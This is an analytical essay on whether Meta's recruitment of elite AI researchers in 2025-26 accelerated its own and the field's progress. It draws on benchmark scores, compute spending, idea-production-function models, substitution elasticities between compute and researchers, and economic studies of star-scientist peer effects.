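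The leading laboratories have also kept improving their models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a score of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November. That month Meta released Muse Ember, a small model for low-cost, repetitive jobs. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) reports that it scored 36 on the index, level with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and eight points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Meta therefore seems to compete on equal terms in small models, but no independent score yet shows it leading in large ones.

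### How much of the gain came from the researchers?

These results fit the claim that concentrating talent helps one company catch up. But Meta changed nearly everything else at the same time, so they don't show how much the talent helped.

Compute is the most obvious alternative explanation. Meta (2026) expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year, about twice what it spent in 2025. It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter, when its free cash flow was negative. Kan and colleagues project that Meta will have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, although much of it will run advertising and recommendation systems instead of training language models.

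Extra compute is a weaker explanation for the jump in April than for later gains, because Muse Spark was small and Meta trained it before most of the 2026 money could have become working data centres. Meta says the jump came from a new network design, better training methods and more careful data selection, which together got much more capability from each unit of compute. If so, this algorithmic progress is the best sign that the new researchers mattered. But the claim is Meta's own, and Llama 4 was an easy model to improve on. Muse Wonder is harder to credit to talent, because Meta trained it at Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale site in Ohio, and Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the model as the next step on the company's "scaling ladder".

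Meta also spent heavily on data. Much of a model's skill at practical work now comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Good tasks and checkers are hard to build. A task has to be realistic, and hard enough that the model often fails but sometimes succeeds. Kan and colleagues report that Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to this work full-time in May 2026 and began recording employees' screens to collect examples of real office work. They consider this Meta's most underrated advantage. If they are right, later gains may come as much from the work of thousands of ordinary engineers as from that of fifty famous researchers.

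The recruits also brought knowledge from their earlier work. Llama 4's released models answered straight away, whereas Muse Spark is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI introduced this approach in 2024 with its o1 model, and Urwin lists Wei, Chung and Shengjia Zhao, who all went to Meta, among the people who worked on it. Even without taking any documents, they would have known which ideas had worked at OpenAI and which had wasted months. That knowledge presumably contributed to the gain from 18 to 52.

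Such knowledge is very valuable to the company that gets it, but it loses value as methods change and rivals publish. In January 2025, before Meta hired any of these people, DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model and a paper explaining how the company had trained it.

Meta began hiring right after its worst release, which is another reason for caution. Organisations tend to do better after an unusually bad result, whatever they change. Meta had made good models before Llama 4 with the staff it was about to reorganise and partly dismiss, so some recovery was likely even without Wang or anyone from OpenAI.

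Other companies also caught up that summer. In the July update from Artificial Analysis, Meta was within single digits of first place, but so were two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z AI, and SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI. None of these three had run a hiring campaign like Meta's. A company can therefore get close to the front without one, though Meta might have taken longer without its own.

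The evidence that gathering researchers speeds up the whole field is much weaker. OpenAI lost at least eleven people to MSL and still shared first place in September 2026, and none of Meta's models has led the overall index. The recruits may have been easier to replace than one would expect from their pay. Or OpenAI might have been further ahead if it had kept them, in which case its loss offset some of what the field gained from Meta's hiring. Meta's campaign may also have pushed its rivals to work faster, but nobody has measured that, and their models were already improving quickly.

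### Laboratories with a different mix

Comparing companies that started with other combinations of researchers and compute helps somewhat to separate the effects of the two, but there are few such companies, and they also differ in many other ways.

xAI put more of its effort into compute. Musk founded it in 2023 with eleven researchers and engineers, several of them from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so it did not lack talent. But what set it apart was speed of construction. In 2024 it built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days, then doubled it in about three months. It raised $12 billion that year and another $20 billion in January 2026. Musk criticised Meta's pay offers and said that strong Meta engineers were joining xAI without them.

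By February 2026 half of xAI's twelve founders had left, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought it. xAI evidently didn't need to keep its original elite group together to stay near the front. In July its Grok 4.5 scored 76 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, against 69 for Muse Spark 1.1 and 80 for the leader. Kan and colleagues report that the company now sells about $26 billion a year of computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. It would have less reason to sell that capacity if it could use it all to build a better model than theirs, so compute alone doesn't seem to have been enough to get ahead of them.

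DeepSeek had far less compute and very few recruits from American laboratories. Liang Wenfeng, who runs a Chinese hedge fund, founded it in 2023 with the fund's money, and it had perhaps 200 staff in early 2025. In a 2025 study, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent some time at an American institution. The study relies on published affiliations, which show where people trained but not who had the important ideas.

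DeepSeek's results alarmed American companies. It reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2,048 chips and would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, a figure that leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Liang had still gathered top talent by hiring selectively from graduates of China's best universities, but few of them had already become famous at rival companies.

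Since then DeepSeek has struggled to keep up with the best models. Its V4 Pro scored 36 on the September index, 17 points behind the leaders and 12 behind Muse Spark 1.3. Liang has said that the American ban on selling advanced chips to China is a bigger constraint on the company than money, and Kan and colleagues likewise think Chinese laboratories have too little compute to reach the frontier. DeepSeek remains strong among models that anyone can download for free. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) claims the lead only among American models, and when Artificial Analysis updated its index twelve days later, models from DeepSeek and Z AI led the downloadable ones.

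Thinking Machines Lab is closer to a pure example of an elite team. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 with a group of well-known researchers and raised $2 billion that summer, before it had a product. Its first product, released in October, was a service for adapting other organisations' models. Rivals soon recruited its staff. Keenable's inventory lists four people leaving for Meta and two co-founders returning to OpenAI within about a year. A small company that depends on a few stars can lose a large part of its value in a week if they leave, and it cannot outbid Meta to keep them.

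Thinking Machines later built its own models. In November 2026 it released Inkling 2 Mini, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly instead of using separate layers for each step. It scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, well below Muse Ember's 36. But it has few parameters active at once, and the testers found that it did very well for its size. This is roughly what one would expect from clever researchers without much compute, although one small model is not enough to judge them by.

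Meta's hiring can't show whether talent is enough to reach AGI, because Meta bought compute and data along with the researchers. Safe Superintelligence is a closer test. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, on the view that progress now depends more on new ideas than on larger models. It had about 20 employees when it raised $2 billion in April 2025, bringing its total to $3 billion. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company, and when Sutskever refused, Meta hired Gross, who was then Safe Superintelligence's chief executive.

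Sutskever has argued that Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion goes further than it seems to, because the company doesn't have to use compute to serve customers, as larger laboratories do. This narrows the gap with those laboratories but doesn't close it, since Meta now spends more than $3 billion on capital every two weeks. Safe Superintelligence chose not to sell anything until it reached its goal, and by the end of 2025 it had not released a model that outsiders could test.

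## How much do additional researchers speed up AI progress?

Economists often use a formula called the idea production function to describe how research effort turns into progress. Charles Jones gave it its usual form in 1995, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) applies it to AI. The formula is far too simple to predict when anyone will build AGI, but it helps separate the reasons why ten times as many researchers may not produce ten times as much progress.

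### The idea production function

The formula is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

A is the level of the technology. For AI it can stand for algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a model needs less compute to reach a given performance. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold by that measure. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, L is research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

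The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers make A rise ten times as fast. If λ is 0.5, A rises only about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of 10), and making it rise ten times as fast would take a hundred times as many researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, call this shortfall a parallelization penalty. Two people may try the same idea without knowing it, and a larger group spends more time keeping its members informed. The value 0.5 is only an example, since nobody has measured λ well for AI.

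The other exponent, φ (phi), describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Earlier discoveries may give researchers better tools, which raises φ, or use up the easy ideas, which lowers it. At φ = 1, a fixed number of researchers improves the technology by the same percentage every year. Below 1, that percentage shrinks as A grows, and a laboratory has to keep adding researchers to keep the growth rate steady.

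For example, suppose φ is 0 and a team raises A by 1 each year from a starting level of 1. After ten years A is 11. With λ at 0.5, a team ten times as large raises A by 3.2 each year and reaches 33. But in the tenth year A grows by 10% for the small team and 11% for the large one, so the extra researchers raised the level of the technology a great deal but made almost no lasting difference to its growth rate.

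However, someone waiting for AGI may care mainly about the level of A. If AGI required A to reach some fixed value, and the small team would take ten years to reach it, the large team would take a little over three. This holds for any value of φ, because existing knowledge helps or hinders both teams equally at each level of A.

That result is encouraging for people who want to hire, but it requires ten times the research labour, and a company that recruits from its rivals mostly moves existing labour between companies. Even for the company, hiring fifty famous researchers makes less difference than it seems. If a laboratory with 1,000 researchers hires fifty people, each as productive as ten of the existing staff, L rises from 1,000 to 1,500. With λ at 0.5, progress speeds up by 22%. This estimate is probably too low, since one person who does the work of ten doesn't have to coordinate with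 nine others. If the penalty applied only to the number of people, not their ability, the gain would be about 46%.

### Why steady progress has needed more researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on φ. It compares the growth of various technologies with the research effort behind them. It defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so productivity falls if an industry needs more researchers to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

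Their clearest example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept this up for decades, but by the time of the study each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by 7% a year, according to a passage from the research quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020). At that rate, each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the one before, and the industry needed ten times as many every 34 years or so to keep the same pace. In the idea production function with λ at 1, this corresponds to a φ of roughly 0.8.

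Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in the other industries and firms they examined. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so an industry that buys more expensive equipment also appears to have more researchers. Chip-making equipment has become extremely expensive, which may explain some of the 18-fold increase.

Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms also put φ below 1. If those estimates are right, a single hiring campaign can speed up progress temporarily, but the faster growth will last only if the number of researchers, or of something that does their work, keeps growing.

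### Brooks's law

With any positive λ, adding people always helps at least a little. But Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, wrote in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law.

One reason is that newcomers need training, and only the people already doing the work can train them. Another is that more people have to talk to one another. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people, and a team of 20 has 190. Some work also can't be divided, because each step depends on the result of the last.

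Suppose ten engineers have 20 person-months of work left, so they will finish in two months. Their manager adds ten more engineers. For the first two months, the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up half of one experienced engineer's time. The team completes 10 person-months of work instead of 20, then needs another half a month with all twenty people working. The project finishes two weeks late. If the engineers had started with 60 person-months of work, the same hiring would have cut the remaining time from six months to four and a half. In this example, hiring speeds up the project only if the original ten have more than three months of work left.

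Brooks's law is therefore a serious warning about adding people during a training run already going badly. It matters much less for a company expecting to spend years on its goal. Meta's new recruits rebuilt its AI software from scratch instead of joining a late project. Brooks admitted that he was oversimplifying "outrageously". Managers can also limit the number of conversations by dividing people into small teams, as Meta did.

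### What happens when compute stays fixed

So far L has been the only input, but AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu replace L in the idea production function with a measure of research effort that combines labour and compute. They use a constant-elasticity function, which economists apply to many kinds of production. With equal weights it is

F = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

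K is the compute available for research and L is research labour, both set to 1 at the start. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory can make up for scarce compute with more researchers. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and each is of limited use without the other.

Suppose the number of researchers grows tenfold while compute stays fixed. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and F is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and F is (0.5 + 0.5 × 3.16)², or about 4.3. F is more than twice as large in the second case, and the gap widens as the number of researchers grows.

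| Researchers, with compute fixed | Research output at σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1 | At σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times as many | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as many | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

Suppose each advance takes one month, half for people to think and write code and half for experiments to run. Ten times as many people might cut the first half to a twentieth of a month, but the experiments would still take half a month, so the total would fall to 0.55 months and advances would come 1.8 times as fast. Even if people did their part instantly, each advance would still take half a month, so the speedup has a ceiling of 2 unless the laboratory gets more compute.

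These figures measure research effort, which is still subject to the parallelization penalty. With λ at 0.5, 1.8 times the research effort makes progress only 1.35 times as fast, and 4.3 times the effort makes it 2.1 times as fast. This adjustment risks some double counting, because a λ estimated from a period when compute was scarce may reflect that shortage rather than the inefficiency of large teams.

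The ceiling also depends on how much of a laboratory's time experiments take to begin with. If they took up a tenth of the month instead of half, the ceiling would be 10, and ten times the researchers would give 5.3 times the output. Such a company has plenty of compute and too few good people to use it, which is roughly how Mark Zuckerberg seems to have seen Meta in 2025. His hiring could therefore make sense even if compute and researchers are complements.

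Compute hasn't stayed fixed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and finds that its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Some of this compute serves customers rather than research. When researchers and compute are complements, more compute makes researchers more valuable. At σ = 0.5, doubling the researchers raises output by 33% if the two inputs start in balance, but by 83% if compute has first grown tenfold. This may partly explain why companies already spending tens of billions of dollars on chips began offering researchers such extraordinary pay.

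The same reasoning applies to different kinds of research work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the tasks that make up AI research as complements. If that is right, ten more experts in network design won't help much at a laboratory that lacks people to prepare its data.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They reasoned that companies choose the cheapest mix of people and compute. If salaries rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 20% more compute per employee, σ is 2. If they hardly change the mix, σ is close to zero, presumably because they can't replace people with chips.

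Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 in their first specification, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's second specification assumes that an experiment must be near the size of the best current models to be worth much. The compute needed for a whole experiment in 2016 would cover only a tiny part of one today. They therefore counted how many experiments of that size a company could afford, instead of measuring its raw compute. Models grew so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than salaries. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make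 researchers and large experiments perfect complements.

These specifications imply very different gains from adding researchers. With equal weights and fixed compute, ten times as many researchers would produce 4.6 times the research output at σ = 2.58, but no increase at σ = 0.

Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is correct. They had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and their headcounts didn't separate researchers from other staff. The weakest part is research compute, which they couldn't observe. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always used one third as much compute for research as for training. In the second specification, this assumption determines the number of large experiments and puts nearly the same compute figure on both sides of the equation. The first specification has better data, but taking the size of training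 runs into account completely changed its estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

The second specification seems closer to how laboratories work, because a method that helps a small model often doesn't help a large one. But the estimate deserves little confidence because it depends so heavily on one assumed ratio.

Estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, suggest that the ratio was badly wrong for at least one company. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data (training material that models generate), basic research and similar work. If all of that counts as research, OpenAI used nine times as much compute for research as for final training, rather than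 a third as much. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since Epoch AI's figure for final runs excludes the smaller runs that prepare for them. A constant error in the ratio would have little effect on Whitfill and Wu's estimates, but the estimates could be invalid if the ratio changed over the years.

Epoch AI's breakdown also shows how much of a laboratory's compute depends on researchers' choices. OpenAI spent most of its research budget on finding out what to train, and its spending on research compute was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. This spending is compatible with either view of σ. A company might buy so many experiments because researchers can't do without them, or because experiments have become a cheap replacement for thinking harder.

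### Where algorithmic progress came from

Another way to judge what researchers contribute is to look at which of their ideas made models more efficient. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that they needed far less compute to reach the same result. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which improvements added up to this figure.

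Gundlach and colleagues removed modern features from small transformers one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most features saved less than half the compute. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects gave a gain of 21.7 times over an LSTM, the older network design that transformers replaced, but combining the features in one model gave a gain of 7.9 times. Even after the researchers added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain was under 100 times.

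Most of the missing progress seems to come from ideas that help more as models get larger. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one that took more compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute used for a typical notable model in 2023, well below that used for the largest models, and estimated a 352-fold gain. They attributed another 3.7-fold gain to a better way of dividing compute between network size and training data, which DeepMind published in 2022. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the progress the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

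They extrapolated far beyond their largest transformer, which had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models in 2023. The two changes still accounted for most of the gains when they varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25%, but the exact multiples could easily be wrong. Their total of 3,360 times is also lower than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. They didn't cover the reasoning models that arrived in 2024, an advance that, by another estimate, is worth as much as using ten times the compute in a model's initial training.

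If the broad picture is correct, a couple of ideas mattered more than many small refinements, so a few unusually good researchers might contribute more than hundreds of ordinary ones. That partly supports gathering top researchers. But the ideas helped so much only because companies kept buying compute. A laboratory that adopted the transformer but stayed small would have gained about as much from better algorithms over the decade as from better chips.

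It also makes A harder to interpret. Suppose a company's researchers discover nothing new, and it trains the same modern design every year with more and more compute. Its algorithms will appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with the old LSTM, but they won't improve compared with an ordinary transformer. Anyone who uses the LSTM comparison to estimate the value of researchers will credit them with progress that came from the added compute.

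### What researchers think would have happened with fewer researchers

AI researchers don't seem to think that the number of researchers matters most, as the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues showed. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives figures for the same question. The median respondent thought 25% of the past decade's progress would have been lost with half the researcher effort, for instance 500 researchers of the same quality instead of 1,000. The median estimate of the loss was 35% with half the funding, 50% with either half the work on training data or half as much progress in algorithms, and 60% with a smaller fall in the cost of computing.

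The 25% figure is surprisingly close to what the idea production function predicts. If λ is 0.5, halving the number of researchers would slow progress by 29%. Taken literally, a 25% loss implies a λ of about 0.4, and ten times as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. The respondents also expected to lose twice as much from halving algorithmic progress as from halving researcher effort, presumably because they thought half as many people would still have found well over half of the ideas.

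The comparison with computing is uneven because the surveyors asked about halving the number of researchers once but, in effect, halving computing twice. They described hardware whose cost had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, which would have made a given amount of compute four times as expensive. If a second halving of researchers also removed a quarter of the remaining progress, the total loss would be 44%, much closer to the 60% for computing. The answers are also untestable guesses about how history would have gone, and most of the respondents were not running the largest laboratories.

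### Better researchers and better experiments

Supporters of hiring elite researchers can reasonably object that the calculations with fixed compute treat each experiment as equally useful, while a researcher with better judgement chooses experiments that are more likely to work. If 5% of a laboratory's experiments lead to an improvement, and new leaders raise that to 10% by choosing better experiments, the laboratory gets as many improvements as it would from doubling its compute. The ceiling of 2 in the earlier example applies to adding more people of the same kind, but people who make each experiment more productive can raise it.

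Whitfill and Wu include a version of this effect. If researchers can predict how a method will perform at full size from an experiment a thousand times smaller, they can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant, so it doesn't affect their estimate of σ. But a company that recruits people who are better at such predictions is in effect buying compute, perhaps quite cheaply. This favors hiring better researchers over hiring more of them, since a laboratory needs only so many people to decide what to run.

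Nobody has measured how much better the best researchers are at predicting from small tests what will work at scale, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that such judgement has limits. They found that the transformer was 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target, but estimated that it was 352 times as efficient at the typical 2023 compute budget. Someone relying on small tests alone would have underestimated the advantage more than fortyfold. A researcher with excellent judgement might have guessed that the advantage would grow, but would still have needed a large run to find out.

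Recruits also save compute if they remember which experiments failed at their old laboratory, as Meta's presumably did. Epoch AI points out that if most of the spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked can reproduce the results for a fraction of the cost. That knowledge could be worth a $100 million pay package to a company trying to catch up, but it speeds up the field much less, because the laboratory that paid for the experiments already had it.

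## Do the best researchers achieve more when they work together?

In most of the calculations so far, a researcher's output is the same wherever she works. But people who want to gather top researchers usually think that a small number of people produce most of the important results, and that these people make one another more productive.

Researchers' output is very unequal. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who publish n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n². For every hundred people who publish one paper, about 25 publish two and one publishes ten. A company that could hire the top 1% of a field would therefore get much more than 1% of the field's results.

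Some of this inequality comes from circumstances, though. A scientist who succeeds early gets more money, better students and better colleagues, and she can't take all of them to a new job. Boris Groysberg and colleagues found in 2008 that star Wall Street analysts did worse for years after changing employers, unless they brought their teams with them or moved to a stronger firm.

It is hard to tell whether good researchers make one another more productive, because they tend to go where other good researchers already are. A strong group may do well only because its members would have done well anywhere. Economists have therefore looked for events that changed who people worked with for reasons unrelated to their own work.

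### Inventors in technology clusters

Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, used patent records to follow 109,846 American inventors. The ten largest clusters in computer science had 69% of the country's inventors in that field. Moretti estimated that the elasticity of patenting with respect to cluster size is 0.0676, which means that an inventor whose cluster doubles in size produces about 4.8% more patents, and one whose cluster grows tenfold produces about 17% more.

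Moretti used two further tests to argue that the clusters caused the extra patents. Wiebe (2026), in a comment accepted by the *American Economic Review*, found serious mistakes in both. One test followed inventors who moved between cities, but the model didn't use the change in cluster size that came with the move. The other used changes in the number of inventors in other cities to isolate growth unrelated to local conditions. The data weren't sorted by city, so the code sometimes subtracted one city's figure from another's instead of comparing a city with itself a year earlier. After Wiebe corrected the mistakes, neither test showed a significant effect.

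This doesn't prove that clusters make no difference, since errors in the records of who moved could hide a real effect. But the correlation may only reflect where productive people choose to live. Wiebe's post *Moretti replication published in AER* also reports that when he treats uncited patents more sensibly, patent quality, measured by citations, falls as clusters grow. Companies in large clusters may file more patents partly to use them in lawsuits.

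Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, used a different method and found an effect. They defined top inventors as the 5% with the most patents over the previous ten years, and tracked 9,178 of their moves between American commuting zones from 1977 to 2009. They used differences in state income tax, which make some moves more likely than others, to predict how many top inventors would arrive in each place, then checked whether the people already there patented more. One additional arrival raised local patenting by 6%. The gain was 4% among inventors who had never worked with the newcomer and had a different employer. Economists call such benefits knowledge spillovers because people get them without paying for them.

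An average zone produced about 86 local patents a year, so 6% is about five extra patents, which is a lot for one arrival to cause but not absurd. In the zone around Santa Clara, California, which produced over 4,000 a year, 6% would be about 260, which is hard to believe. The percentage is presumably much smaller in places that already have many top inventors, which is where AI companies do most of their hiring. The method also assumes that taxes in New Jersey affect patenting in California only through the top inventors who move. If those taxes also drive out companies or less productive inventors, the estimate is too high.

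### When a colleague dies or loses his post

A sudden death changes a scientist's colleagues without anyone choosing it. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008; final version 2010) examined 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. It compared their coauthors at American medical schools (5,267 pairs of scientist and coauthor) with similar researchers whose eminent coauthors had lived. After the death, the coauthors' publications, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover.

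Each star had an average of 47 such coauthors, so their combined loss equals the output of between two and four average collaborators, in addition to the loss of the star's own work. The loss was larger for coauthors who worked on topics closely related to the star's, and physical distance mattered less than similarity of topic. The loss was no larger when the star had good connections to the main funding agency, so the coauthors seem to have lost a source of ideas more than help with funding.

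In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, used the dismissals to test whether losing colleagues hurt the scientists who remained. He used records of the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Within two years the government dismissed between 13% and 18% of the scientists in each subject, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann, and the universities couldn't fill most of the posts quickly. Some departments lost nobody, so Waldinger could compare them with the departments that lost scientists.

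Waldinger found no evidence that a strong department makes its members more productive. He found no drop in publications among those who stayed in the worst-hit departments, even when the department had lost scientists of very high quality. He also found no peer effect when he counted only colleagues with the same specialism, such as theoretical physics.

In the 2009 working paper, Waldinger also studied coauthors, many of whom worked at different universities. He estimated that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, and that the loss mattered only if the collaboration was recent. This result deserves somewhat less weight because the abstract of the published version omits it, but it agrees well with the evidence from biomedicine.

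The departments still suffered from losing these scientists. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2012) compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientific talent reduced a department's output by 0.21 standard deviations, about four times the effect of losing 10% of its facilities. The dismissed scientists had contributed mostly through their own work and their help to collaborators elsewhere.

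### Newcomers and small teams

A star scientist can help her collaborators and still hold back other people in the field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this by studying the effects of the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. They used an algorithm that groups papers by content to identify the small subfields each star had worked in, then compared these with similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

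After a star scientist's death, collaborators published less in the star's subfields, as in the earlier study. But Azoulay and colleagues found that the number of articles there by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6% on average. The increase came mainly from scientists in other fields, not from the star's established competitors. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

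Outsiders probably stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a leading figure on her own subject, not because the stars controlled grants or journals. Even after a star's death, fewer newcomers entered if her circle was close-knit or her collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding. The study supports the conclusion that a field which follows one star may overlook good ideas from elsewhere, but in Inverse's *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field*, Graff Zivin insists that it doesn't show stars to be bad for science.

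Team size may matter too. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, a 2019 study, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They measured whether a work replaced what came before or built on it with the formula

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

Here n_i is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, n_j is the number that cite both, and n_k is the number that cite only the references. If six later works cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, D is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A score of 1 would mean that later researchers no longer needed the earlier work, while a negative score would mean that most works citing the paper also cited its references.

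Wu and colleagues found that smaller teams tend to score higher on D, while larger teams more often develop existing ideas. The difference appears even between one person and a team of ten. John Walsh, who studies innovation, suggested to The Conversation that small teams take more chances because they risk less money and fewer careers. But Wu and colleagues couldn't assign people to teams at random, and teams of different sizes choose different problems. D also depends on citing habits, since a paper with a long list of references has more chances to share one with later work. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that small teams do a different kind of research than it is evidence that splitting up a large team would make its members more original.

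### Why the results differ

The difference between sharing a project and sharing a workplace reconciles the studies of deaths and dismissals, which otherwise seem to conflict. In both biomedicine and German science, researchers' work suffered when they lost someone they were working with on related ideas. Losing a colleague who only shared their workplace did not measurably harm the German professors' work, perhaps because they already discussed it by letter with specialists elsewhere.

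Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of local faculty strongly affected the later careers of PhD students but didn't affect professors. Students don't yet have a network outside their university, so they depend more on whoever is nearby. A laboratory might therefore gain more by putting its best researchers with promising beginners than with one another.

After a star researcher dies, her collaborators produce less and outsiders produce more. Both can happen because a star can make her line of research more productive while discouraging people from trying others. Whether the field as a whole gains depends on how good her line of research is compared with the ones nobody tried.

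### How much of this applies to AI laboratories

A team that trains a large model is more like a group of coauthors than a German physics department. Its members work on the same system, and a bad decision about data can waste the work of the people who designed the network. So the lack of a local peer effect in Germany is weak evidence against bringing a team together. The losses among coauthors are better evidence, but they come from people who wrote some papers together, not from full-time teams.

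Secrecy is another reason to expect larger effects in AI. German scientists and modern biologists publish their main results, so someone at another university can learn most of what a star has discovered. The leading AI companies publish much less about how they train their models, so being inside the company matters more.

The finding about newcomers probably applies less well to AI. In 2019 Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their results to "big science", in which equipment is so expensive that a few large teams dominate a field, as in particle physics. Frontier AI is much closer to big science than to biomedicine. If a famous researcher left the field, an outsider with a different idea would still need thousands of chips to test it at full scale. Universities can more easily enter research that needs only small models.

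The need for compute also weakens the comparison with the bombed universities. A chemistry department could improvise after losing a building, but a laboratory that lost most of its chips would have to stop training large models. Adding a star researcher to a team with fixed compute may also leave everyone else with fewer experiments. The coauthors studied by Azoulay and colleagues did not face this problem because they mostly ran their own laboratories.

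Patents are a poor measure of progress towards AGI, because one idea that lets models keep improving with scale could matter more than thousands of small inventions. The 4% and 6% gains therefore can't be used to estimate how much sooner AGI will arrive.

### What a move between laboratories adds

Poaching a researcher doesn't increase the total number of researchers, so it speeds up the field only if she gets more done in her new job, her knowledge reaches people who lacked it, or the hiring draws newcomers into AI.

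She might get more done because the new company gives her more compute or better colleagues. Suppose she raises the output of the 20 people she works with by 7%, roughly the effect in *Superstar Extinction*. If her old colleagues each produce 5 units of research a year without her help, her old company loses 7 units when she leaves, in addition to her own work. If her 20 new colleagues also produce 5 units each, her arrival adds 7, and the field's total output doesn't change. If they produce 10 each, it adds 14, and the field gains 7. But strong colleagues may have less to learn from her. If she raises their output by only 3%, her arrival adds 6 units, and the field loses 1.

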